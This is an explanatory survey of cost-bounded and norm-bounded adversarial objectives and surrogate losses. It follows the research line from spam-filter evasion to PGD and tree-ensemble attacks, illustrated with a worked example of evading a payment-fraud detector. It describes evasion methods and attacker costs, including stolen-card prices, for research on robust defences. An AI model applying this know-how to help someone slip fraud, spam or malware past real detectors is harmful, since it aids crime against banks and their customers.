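# Cost-bounded adversarial objectives: attackers with a spending limit, and the surrogate losses used to model them

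## Background: classifiers, evasion attacks and attack budgets

A cost-bounded adversarial objective is a formal description of an attacker who tries to make a classifier give a wrong answer on a limited budget. For example, a thief with stolen card details might pay for a new email address or a different card to try to get a payment past a fraud detector. Researchers use the objective to measure how much it costs to fool a given classifier, and to train classifiers that cost more to fool. A surrogate loss replaces the attacker's yes-or-no goal of fooling the classifier with a continuous quantity that standard optimisation methods can work on.

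Fraud detection is the usual example. Payment card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Because fraudulent payments are rare among honest ones, checking every transaction by hand would cost too much, so machine-learning models do most of the screening.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A fraud detector has two classes, 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate payments. Its input is a transaction, x, and the correct class for that transaction is the label, y. A training procedure sets the sorting rule by adjusting the program's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels on past transactions as closely as possible.

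Most classifiers first compute a decision score f(x), then compare it with a threshold to make a decision. Here the score is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the estimated probability of fraud. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write the decision as F(x) = 1[f(x) > 1/2], where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

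The threshold of one half is only a convention. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives it as the default, but also includes an example from an insurance company where the best threshold, by the company's own measure of utility, is around 0.02. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. Accuracy is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. In IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% are fraudulent, so a program that approves every transaction is right 96.5% of the time.

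### Data in tables

Transactions are tabular data. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a tabular dataset as N rows and d columns, where each row is one instance (here, one transaction) and each column is one feature. A numeric feature, such as the amount paid, is a quantity, and a categorical feature, such as the card type or country, takes one of several named values.

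Models compute with numbers, so programmers have to recode categories, usually with one-hot encoding. A column with three possible card types becomes three columns, and each row has a 1 in one of them and 0 in the others. Visa might be (1, 0, 0) and Mastercard (0, 1, 0). No real card corresponds to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is a problem for any method that changes inputs in small steps.

The numbers in an image all describe pixel colours. Kireev and colleagues point out that the columns of a table can hold different kinds of data, such as salary, age and marital status. A change of 1 therefore means something different in each column, and may mean nothing in a column such as marital status.

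### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training. As an example of evasion outside the laboratory, the taxonomy cites US federal prosecutors' account of a New Jersey man who wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

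An attack on tabular data can be as simple as editing one field. In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues give the example of a $267 Visa payment with Italy as the billing country and a recipient email address at epfl.ch. The detector flags the payment, but lets it pass when the attacker changes only the email address, to one at gmail.com.

An attacker's methods depend on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model fully and can calculate how any change to an input affects the score. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Kireev and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who receives the score f(x) for any input x. This is fairly generous to the attacker, since a bank has no obvious reason to tell a customer the score.

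Three more definitions fix what the attacker can do.

The **feasible set**, 𝓕(x, y), contains every version of the input that the attacker can produce, regardless of cost. (The script letter distinguishes it from the classifier F.) An attacker can enter a different email address but, as Zeng and colleagues note, cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records or a platform's internal risk scores. The set also excludes impossible records, such as a negative payment, because the system can reject them before the classifier scores them.

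The **cost function**, c(x, x'), measures the money, hours of work or computing time the attacker needs to turn the input x into x'. Kireev and colleagues require only that the cost be zero if nothing changes and positive if anything does. Unlike a distance, it can differ by direction. Passing off a new account as an old one may mean buying an old account, while the reverse takes a minute and costs almost nothing.

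The **budget**, ε, is the most the attacker will spend on one input. Under the cost-bounded objective, the attacker looks for any x' in the feasible set that the classifier mislabels and that satisfies c(x, x') ≤ ε.

### Three changes to one payment

Suppose that a fraud detector flags every transaction with a score above 0.5, and that a fraudulent transaction scores 0.90. The attacker can change three fields:

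- the device, for $0.10, which lowers the score by 0.10;
- the email domain, for $0.20, which lowers it by 0.15;
- the payment card, for $20, which lowers it by 0.50.

The prices are those Kireev and colleagues assumed for the IEEE-CIS data. They reasoned that software can disguise a device with little effort, that a new email address takes somewhat longer because a person usually has to register it, and that a card cost about $20 on US-based darknet markets when they wrote. The scores are invented, as is the simplifying rule that the reductions add up. In a real detector, a new device might have no effect on the score by itself but a large effect when combined with a new card.

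The attacker can make or skip each change, which gives eight combinations. The last two columns hold two loss functions, explained below.

| Changes | Cost | Score | Decision | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | 0.90 | flagged | 0 | 0.15 |
| Device | $0.10 | 0.80 | flagged | 0 | 0.32 |
| Email | $0.20 | 0.75 | flagged | 0 | 0.42 |
| Device and email | $0.30 | 0.65 | flagged | 0 | 0.62 |
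| Card | $20.00 | 0.40 | passes | 1 | 1.32 |
| Card and device | $20.10 | 0.30 | passes | 1 | 1.74 |
| Card and email | $20.20 | 0.25 | passes | 1 | 2.00 |
| All three | $20.30 | 0.15 | passes | 1 | 2.74 |

With a budget of $10, the attacker can afford the first four rows, but the best of them still scores 0.65, so no affordable change evades the detector. With $20, the card alone evades it, with a score of 0.40. An attacker with $19.99 is no better off than one with 30 cents, because no combination costs between those two amounts.

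The table also uses the simplifying assumption that the price of several changes is the sum of their separate prices. Kireev and colleagues call such costs modular. The assumption would fail if a darknet seller included a free matching email account with every card.

The cheapest successful attack depends on both the threshold and the prices. If the threshold is raised to 0.7, changing the device and email is enough, for $0.30. If it is lowered to 0.35, changing the card alone no longer works, and the attacker also has to use a new device, for $20.10 in total. At 0.1, none of the eight combinations gets through, but the classifier would probably block many honest customers too.

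The defence also depends on the prices being right. If cards fell to $10, the attacker with a $10 budget would succeed, and a defender who had relied on the $20 figure would be exposed. Underestimating the price is harmless, because the same attacker would still fail if cards cost more than $20. Kireev and colleagues make the general point that the defender needs a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a system that withstands an attacker with cheap tools also withstands one who pays more for the same tools.

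### Losses and gradients

With eight combinations, we can read the answer from a table. Real transactions have far more fields and possible values, so attackers and defenders need to search for it. Most efficient search methods rely on a loss function, which measures how wrong the classifier is on an input.

The most direct choice is the **0-1 loss**, or misclassification indicator, 1[F(x') ≠ y], which equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The attacker wants a loss of 1, while the defender wants to keep it at 0 on as many inputs as possible.

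The **gradient** of a function, written ∇, is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the function rises as that number increases. Gradient methods move the input slightly in the direction that raises the function fastest, recompute the gradient and repeat. A defender training a model does the same with the model's parameters, but moves them in the direction that lowers the function fastest.

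The 0-1 loss gives these methods no useful gradient. As the score of the fraudulent transaction falls from 0.90, the loss stays at 0 until the score reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there. The gradient is zero on both flat stretches and undefined at the jump. An attacker who has lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.65 is much closer to success, but the loss and its gradient are the same as at the start. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) describes this discontinuity as an obstacle both to finding adversarial examples and to adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on such examples.

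The standard remedy is a **surrogate loss**, ℓ(f(x'), y), a continuous function that one optimises in place of the 0-1 loss. The most common is cross-entropy. For a fraudulent transaction (y = 1) it is

ℓ = −log₂ f(x').

At a score of 0.90, this loss is 0.15 and its slope is about −1.6, so each 0.01 that the attacker takes off the score adds roughly 0.016 to the loss. The slope gives the attacker a direction to move in. Changing the device raises the loss from 0.15 to 0.32, and changing the email domain as well raises it to 0.62, so both steps count as progress although the detector still flags the payment. The logarithm has base 2 so that the loss equals exactly 1 at the threshold of 0.5. Most software uses the natural logarithm, which multiplies every value by about 0.69 and doesn't change which input has the highest loss.

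Robey and colleagues explain that people train with surrogates that are never smaller than the 0-1 loss. In the table, every entry in the last column is at least as large as the one beside it. A defender who lowers the average surrogate loss therefore also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. The attacker tries to raise the surrogate loss, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee an error. For example, the loss of 0.62 is four times the starting value, and the payment is still blocked.

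Another continuous quantity is the **margin**, the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the right class. With two classes, the score for "legitimate" is 1 − f(x'), so the margin for a fraudulent payment is 1 − 2f(x'). It starts at −0.80, rises to −0.30 after the device and email changes, and reaches +0.20 after the card change. Unlike the cross-entropy, the margin is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right.

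A continuous loss deals with only half of the difficulty, because the card type is still a category. A small step along the gradient from Visa towards Mastercard lands on a mixture of the two, which is not a real card type. Gradient-based methods for categorical data need a relaxation, which replaces the discrete set of real options with a larger continuous set.

### Norms

Research on images mostly limits the attacker by distance rather than cost. A **norm**, written ‖x' − x‖, measures the size of the change from x to x' as a single number. The L1 norm sums the absolute changes in the entries, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any entry. A norm constraint requires this number to stay below a limit, usually so that a person would not notice the change.

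Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, name these three norms as the usual limits for image attacks and argue that they do not carry over reliably to tables, because changes within the limit often break the rules of the data. In the fraud example, the norms also fail to reflect the attacker's costs, even when every change is valid. Under one-hot encoding, switching categories turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the L1 distance is 2, the L2 distance is about 1.41 and the L∞ distance is 1, whichever categorical feature changes. Changing the device and changing the card therefore move the transaction equally far under all three norms, although a new card costs 200 times as much as a new device.

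Combining changes makes the mismatch between distance and cost worse. Changing both the device and the email domain gives an L1 distance of 4 for $0.30, while changing the card gives a distance of 2 for $20. An L1 limit of 2 would therefore allow the $20 change and forbid the $0.30 combination.

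## 2004 to 2018: from least-cost attacks to distance limits and surrogate losses

The first formal studies of evasion measured attacks by their cost to the attacker. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its beginning to 2004, ten years before the work on image classifiers that is commonly thought to have started it. The pressing problem then was spam. A spammer could get a message past a filter by adding harmless words or misspelling incriminating ones, but each edit made the advertisement a little worse, so the spammer wanted to make as few as possible.

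### A spammer who weighs gain against cost

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. Changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ' costs the adversary Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ'), and the cost of a changed message is the sum over its features:

W(x, x') = Σᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ').

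The prices in the payment fraud example add up in the same way. The adversary gains ΔU when a message gets through. It looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message through, makes that change if it costs less than ΔU, and otherwise sends the message unaltered.

The filter was naive Bayes, then the usual choice for spam. It gives each feature a number, the logarithm of how much more often that feature value occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds these numbers up and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The amount by which the total exceeds the threshold is the gap. The adversary then has to solve an integer program:

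minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ') · δ(i, xᵢ') subject to Σ Δ(i, xᵢ') · δ(i, xᵢ') ≥ gap(x).

Here δ(i, xᵢ') is 1 if the adversary makes that change and 0 if not, and Δ(i, xᵢ') is how much the change lowers the total. Each feature can take at most one new value.

The fraudulent payment that scores 0.90 is a small example of this problem. The thief has to lower the score by 0.40. At the prices given earlier, a thief who always buys the best value for money first would buy the device, then the email address, then the card, and would pay $20.30, although the card alone would be enough and costs $20.

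With thousands of features, such shortcuts can miss the cheapest combination by more than 30 cents. Dalvi and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. In practice the problem is easier, because the adversary can round the log-odds to whole units and use dynamic programming, which takes time proportional to the gap, in units, times the number of possible feature values.

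Dalvi and colleagues' main theorem about the game covers a simpler cost model, in which the adversary can turn one message into another either for one unit or not at all. This game always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But that number grows exponentially with the number of features, and both players would need to know the probability of every message. Dalvi and colleagues therefore studied a single move by each player, in which the adversary attacks an ordinary filter and the defender, anticipating this attack, builds a new one. To classify a message x', the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the adversary would have turned into x'.

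The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Each spam message that got through was worth 20 units to the adversary and each added word cost 1, so in effect the adversary had a budget of 20 words per message. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

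These results overstate how well a defender would do, because they assume the defender knows the adversary's costs, gain and method exactly, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. The game also failed to settle when they ran it for more rounds. The filter learned to treat the harmless words that spammers were adding as signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as signs of spam, and the spammers went back to using them.

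### Finding a cheap attack by trial and error

The adversary in this game knows the filter's parameters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied one who doesn't, and who can only send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. This attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it delivers, and an ideal message xᵃ, the one with the best sales pitch. The cost of sending x instead is

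a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Lowd and Meek call this cost linear, and uniform if every aᵢ is 1. A uniform cost is the L1 distance under another name. The attacker's task is to find a message that the filter delivers and whose cost is the lowest possible, or within a fixed factor of the lowest, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

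They proved what such an attacker can achieve against linear classifiers, which block a message when a weighted sum of its features, w · x, exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous, the least cost has a simple formula. Closing the gap with feature i alone costs gap × aᵢ/|wᵢ|, and no mixture of features is cheaper than the best single one, so

least cost = gap(xᵃ) / maxᵢ (|wᵢ|/aᵢ).

The attacker needs to learn which feature has the highest ratio of weight to cost. To find it, they change the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision flips. They then move to a point very close to the threshold and measure how much each feature has to change to flip the decision again. Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure gets within any chosen percentage of the least cost with polynomially many queries. The procedure requires an attacker who can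 change a single feature as much as necessary, which few real features allow.

Boolean features, such as whether a word is present, can change only once, so the attacker usually has to combine several changes. For these features, Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete. They also proved that, under uniform costs, the attacker can find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes without deciding this. The attacker starts from the delivered message and repeatedly undoes a change or replaces two changes with a single different one, provided the message still gets past the filter. The search stops when neither move is possible.

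The factor of two comes from a short argument. Suppose that the changes must lower the score by G in total and that the best solution uses m of them. At least one of those lowers the score by G/m or more. Now suppose that the attacker has stopped with more than 2m changes. Leaving out any one of them gets the message blocked, so the remaining 2m or more lower the score by less than G. Some pair among them must therefore lower it by less than G/m. Swapping that pair for the single strong change would save one change and still evade the filter, so the attacker had not finished after all. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two solutions share.)

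This argument is based on the number of changes, not their prices. Suppose the two weak changes are a new device and a new email address, which together cost $0.30, and the strong one is a new card, which costs $20. The swap then reduces the number of changes but makes the attack 67 times as expensive, so the guarantee for Boolean features doesn't apply when costs are measured in money.

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. More than half the successful attacks had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and the worst exceeded the minimum by 50%. Against the naive Bayes filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. A spammer with a test account might be able to make that many queries, but a bank would presumably notice a thief who tried 261,000 payments.

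### From the least cost to a budget

Both papers ask for the cheapest attack, whereas the cost-bounded objective asks whether any attack fits within a budget. The two questions have the same answer, in the following sense. Let

c*(x) = min { c(x, x') : x' ∈ 𝓕(x, y) and F(x') ≠ y }

be the least cost of evading the classifier from x. It is 0 if the classifier already mislabels x, and infinite if nothing in the feasible set works.

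An attacker with budget ε succeeds exactly when c*(x) ≤ ε. If c*(x) ≤ ε, the attacker can afford the cheapest evading input. Conversely, if the attacker can afford some evading input, the cheapest one costs no more than that, so c*(x) ≤ ε. (If the feasible set is continuous there may be no cheapest input, only ever cheaper ones, but this matters only for a budget exactly at the limit.) Over n inputs, the attacker's success rate is

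S(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[c*(xᵢ) ≤ ε].

The attack's success rate, as a function of budget, is the cumulative distribution of the least costs c*. Computing c* for every input therefore gives the success rate at every budget without running another attack.

For example, take five fraudulent payments with different starting scores, and the same threshold, prices and reductions as before.

| Starting score | Reduction needed | Cheapest way to evade | Least cost c* |
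|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | none | no change | $0.00 |
| 0.58 | 0.08 | device | $0.10 |
| 0.72 | 0.22 | device and email | $0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | card | $20.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.47 | card | $20.00 |

The attacker's success rate is 20% with no money, 40% from $0.10, 60% from $0.30 and 100% from $20. A bank that tested only a $10 budget would measure 60%, but would not learn that attackers reach the same rate with $0.30 or that every attack succeeds from $20.

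Comparing two detectors at a single budget can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a rival detector costs exactly $5 to evade on every payment. It stops every payment from an attacker with $1 and none from an attacker with $10, while the first detector lets through 60% in both cases.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found such reversals among real image classifiers. They define robust accuracy at ε as the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. This equals 1 − S(ε) when the cost is a norm. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking when the L2 limit changed. Biggio and Roli likewise recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because a classifier that is more accurate than another in normal use may fail sooner under attack.

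The equivalence assumes that the search always finds the lowest-cost evading input. A real attack may find one that costs more than c*, or miss one that exists. Measured success rates are therefore lower bounds, and the classifier may be weaker than these rates suggest.

Dalvi and colleagues' adversary already has a budget in this sense. It makes the change only if the cost is less than ΔU, so it is equivalent to an attacker with a budget just below ΔU who never spends more than necessary.

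### Spending more to be safe

That habit leaves the attacker exposed. A least-cost attack usually ends just past the threshold, and a small adjustment to the threshold is enough to catch it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, therefore gave the attacker a different aim, to push the classifier's score g as low as possible within a maximum distance:

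minimise g(x') subject to d(x', x) ≤ d_max.

In the fraud example, the $20 card change stops working if the bank lowers its threshold to 0.35, but an attacker who has spent another 30 cents to make all three changes still gets through.

Minimising a score also suits gradient methods because the score, unlike the decision, is continuous. Biggio and colleagues took repeated steps down the gradient and, whenever a step went beyond d_max, moved the point back to the edge of the allowed region. They still thought of the limit as a cost, writing that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the manipulations, and that its form depends on the application.

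The main test was malware in PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so the attack allowed only additions, and d_max limited how many. A linear classifier missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had only an approximate copy of the classifier, trained on 100 files.

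Neural networks seemed much more robust mainly because the search was weak. Their score was almost flat far from the threshold, so the gradient could not guide the search. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, evasion became much more likely.

### Images, and changes too small to see

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked the least-cost question about images, with distance in place of cost. For an image x whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r that produces that label:

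minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

In their notation, f is the predicted label itself. Searching under the label condition is hard, so they replaced it with a continuous loss and minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), trying different weights c to find an adversarial example close to x.

They found one for every image they tried. In one demonstration, a well-known network labelled a series of photographs as ostriches after changes that people could hardly see. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits almost unreadable, but the classifier still got 51% right.

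Kireev and colleagues write that after this discovery, researchers largely abandoned the attacker's costs in favour of norms and other mathematical distances. Szegedy and colleagues still looked for the smallest attack, however.

A norm was a sensible choice for images. Changing a pixel costs nothing, and the attacker's main constraint is that a person may notice. Unlike the columns of a table, the pixels all have the same unit, so adding up their changes or taking the largest one gives a meaningful number. As Szegedy and colleagues point out, a change too small to see doesn't normally change what a picture shows, so the defender can train on the changed image with the original label.

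In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for the L∞ norm based on the limited precision of digital images. These images often store each pixel with 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not react to changes that would be discarded this way, and a small enough L∞ limit allows only such changes.

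They also explained why such small changes can have a large effect. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction helps shifts the score of a linear classifier with weights w by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each has a weight of 0.1 and the score must move by 1 to change the label, it is enough to change every pixel by 1/78.4, or about 0.013, which is around three of the 255 grey levels. To alter as few pixels as possible, the attacker would have to change ten of them by the full range from black to white. The total change is 10 in both cases, but people would easily see the ten altered pixels and would probably miss the 784 faint changes.

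The kind of attack a researcher finds therefore depends on the choice of limit. In Lowd and Meek's model, every change adds to the attacker's cost, so the attacker concentrates on the feature that gives the most effect for its cost. Under an L∞ limit, changing one more pixel adds no cost, so the attacker changes all of them, which a fraudster who had to pay for each altered field would not do.

For a network that isn't linear, Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step based on the gradient of the loss, the fast gradient sign method:

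x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

It is an approximate answer to the **norm-bounded objective**, which became the standard description of an attacker:

maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) subject to ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

The method was fast enough to use during training. In one MNIST experiment, adversarial training reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Norms had known weaknesses even for images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote that no distance perfectly measures what people see as similar. ε also has a ceiling, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can be expected to label. Fraud has no such ceiling, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud however much the thief spends on disguising it.

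### Which loss to optimise

By 2016 researchers were using several continuous losses in place of the attacker's yes-or-no goal, and Carlini and Wagner compared seven of them. Most are variations on cross-entropy or the margin. Both are easiest to write with logits, the raw numbers Z₁, ..., Z_K that a network computes for its K classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(Zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Zₖ). For an input with correct label y, the **cross-entropy loss** is

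ℓ_CE = −ln p_y = ln(Σₖ exp(Zₖ)) − Z_y,

and the **margin loss** is

ℓ_M = max over j ≠ y of Zⱼ, minus Z_y.

The margin in the fraud example used probabilities instead of logits. The two versions always have the same sign but different slopes.

With two classes, ℓ_CE = ln(1 + exp(ℓ_M)), so the two losses rise together and the same input maximises both. For the payment that scores 0.90, the logit margin is −2.20 and the cross-entropy is 0.11. After the device and email changes, the margin is −0.62 and the cross-entropy is 0.43. After the card change alone, they are 0.41 and 0.92. With three or more classes, the two losses can rank inputs differently, and Robey and colleagues later showed that the input with the highest cross-entropy may be one that the classifier still labels correctly.

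The slopes matter to a gradient search even with two classes. When the logit margin rises by a small amount, the cross-entropy rises by 1 − p_y times that amount, so it flattens as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. The factor is 0.1 when p_y is 0.90 and one millionth when p_y is 0.999999.

Carlini and Wagner's attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ),

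where δ is the change to the image, and h is a loss designed to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier chooses t. The weight c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. They ran each loss on 1,000 attacks, and reported results for MNIST. With randomly chosen target classes and their preferred way of keeping pixels in range, cross-entropy and the logit margin both succeeded every time. The average L2 distance was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the logit margin. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

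They traced the problem with cross-entropy, the loss that earlier papers had suggested most often, to the weight c. The gradient of the loss was tiny near the original image and roughly half a million times larger near the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was far too large by the end, so the search moved quickly towards the target class and did little to keep the distance small.

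Their final attack used the logit margin with a parameter κ for confidence:

h(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Z_t, −κ ).

With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing more from the loss after reaching the target class, as in a least-cost attack. A larger κ rewards going further past the boundary, as Biggio and colleagues' attacker did. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind to break defensive distillation, succeeding on every image, although the defence had appeared to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

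During the search, they ignored the fact that a stored pixel takes one of 256 whole values. They rounded afterwards, which made the attack only slightly worse. Rounding works because neighbouring grey levels look alike and affect the classifier in similar ways. It doesn't work for a categorical feature such as card type, because a mixture of Visa and Mastercard has no similar value to round to.

### Min-max training and projected gradient descent

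Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the defence into a single formula:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, L is the loss, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the inputs and labels in the data. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change, and in the outer minimum the defender chooses θ to make the average of that loss as low as possible. In the experiments, L was cross-entropy and S was an L∞ box, which allows each pixel to change by at most ε.

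To solve the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size α and corrects the result each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The projection Π moves the point to the nearest allowed point. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attacker increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

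In an example of one step on a two-pixel image, the original image is x = (0.50, 0.20), the limit ε is 0.10 and the step size α is 0.04. The attacker has already taken a few steps and reached xₜ = (0.58, 0.16), where the gradient of the loss is (2.0, −0.3).

1. The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1), so the attacker adds 0.04 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.04 from the second, which gives (0.62, 0.12). The sizes 2.0 and 0.3 make no difference.
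2. The first pixel may lie between 0.40 and 0.60 and the second between 0.10 and 0.30. The first is out of range, so the projection moves it back to 0.60. The second stays where it is.
3. The result is xₜ₊₁ = (0.60, 0.12), and the attacker computes a new gradient there.

In training, the defender runs several such steps on each example, starting from a random point in the box, and then updates θ to lower the loss on the changed images. The update treats each adversarial example as fixed, although the attacker would have found a different one for a different θ. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in their experiments.

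They also could not prove that PGD finds the worst change in the box. Their evidence was that searches from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images ended in many different places but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. An ordinary network scored 6.4% even against the one-step method. CIFAR-10 was harder, and with a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. An ordinary network scored 95.2% on unaltered photographs. They also found that training on one-step examples gave no protection against PGD at larger limits, because the network learned to recognise the narrow range of changes that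 the one-step method produces.

Those results were strong against the attacks of 2017. Benchmarks now use groups of attacks, such as the four in AutoAttack, because a single weak attack may miss an adversarial example, as Scionis and colleagues note.

In the min-max formula, S can be the set of changes a thief can make for $20; it need not be a box or involve a norm. PGD is more restrictive because it must take small steps and quickly find the nearest allowed point. For an L∞ box, it can find that point by clipping each pixel separately. A set of card types, email domains and devices with different prices allows no small steps, and finding the nearest affordable payment requires a search.

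## 2016 to 2021: security research returns to costs

Fraud, malware and spam detectors rely on features that attackers change in different ways and at different costs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that a new domain name costs a spammer less than a new server. Malware authors can easily remove a digital signature from a program, but adding one from Microsoft is very difficult. A norm can't represent this asymmetry because it treats a change and its reverse as equal in size.

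Rescaling doesn't remove the differences in units between numeric columns. Suppose ages in a table run from 18 to 98 and incomes from $0 to $500,000, and a programmer rescales both columns to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ limit of 0.1 then allows a change of 8 years or $50,000. Adding one customer with an income of $5 million raises the allowed change in income to $500,000, although the attacker is no more capable.

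Imperceptibility is not a sensible test for changes to categorical features. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023), Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. Costs can also differ between values in the same column. Kireev and colleagues note that anyone can get a gmail.com address, while an rr.com address may be unavailable because the provider accepts no new users.

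### Exact attacks on decision trees

Many of these detectors are ensembles of decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is below $100, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds its trees' numbers and compares the total with a threshold. A random forest grows its trees independently, while gradient boosting grows each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In both cases the score changes only in jumps, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

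Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, a paper presented at a conference in 2016, returned to the search for the least-cost attack. They wrote that their distance d can represent the attacker's cost, and their method accepts a separate price αᵢ for each feature:

d(x, x') = Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[xᵢ ≠ xᵢ'].

With prices of $0.10, $0.20 and $20, this is the cost function of the payment example. Their experiments, however, used ordinary norms.

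They proved that finding any input that a tree ensemble puts in a given class is NP-complete, whatever the distance. Their practical method is a mixed-integer linear program, which a standard solver can handle for many real ensembles:

1. Each question in the trees gets a variable p, equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The answers have to agree with each other. An amount below $100 is also below $500, so p₁₀₀ ≤ p₅₀₀.
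2. Each leaf gets a variable equal to 1 if the input ends there. Exactly one leaf per tree can be 1, and it must match the answers on the path to it.
3. The sum of the chosen leaves' numbers must fall on the other side of the threshold.
4. The solver minimises the distance, which for most norms is a weighted sum of the p variables.

When the solver finishes, the evading input it returns is provably the nearest, up to a small numerical tolerance. Kantchelian and colleagues ran it on images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. The boosted trees and the random forest mislabelled at most 0.25% of the test images, but they were the easiest of the seven models to evade under all four distances.

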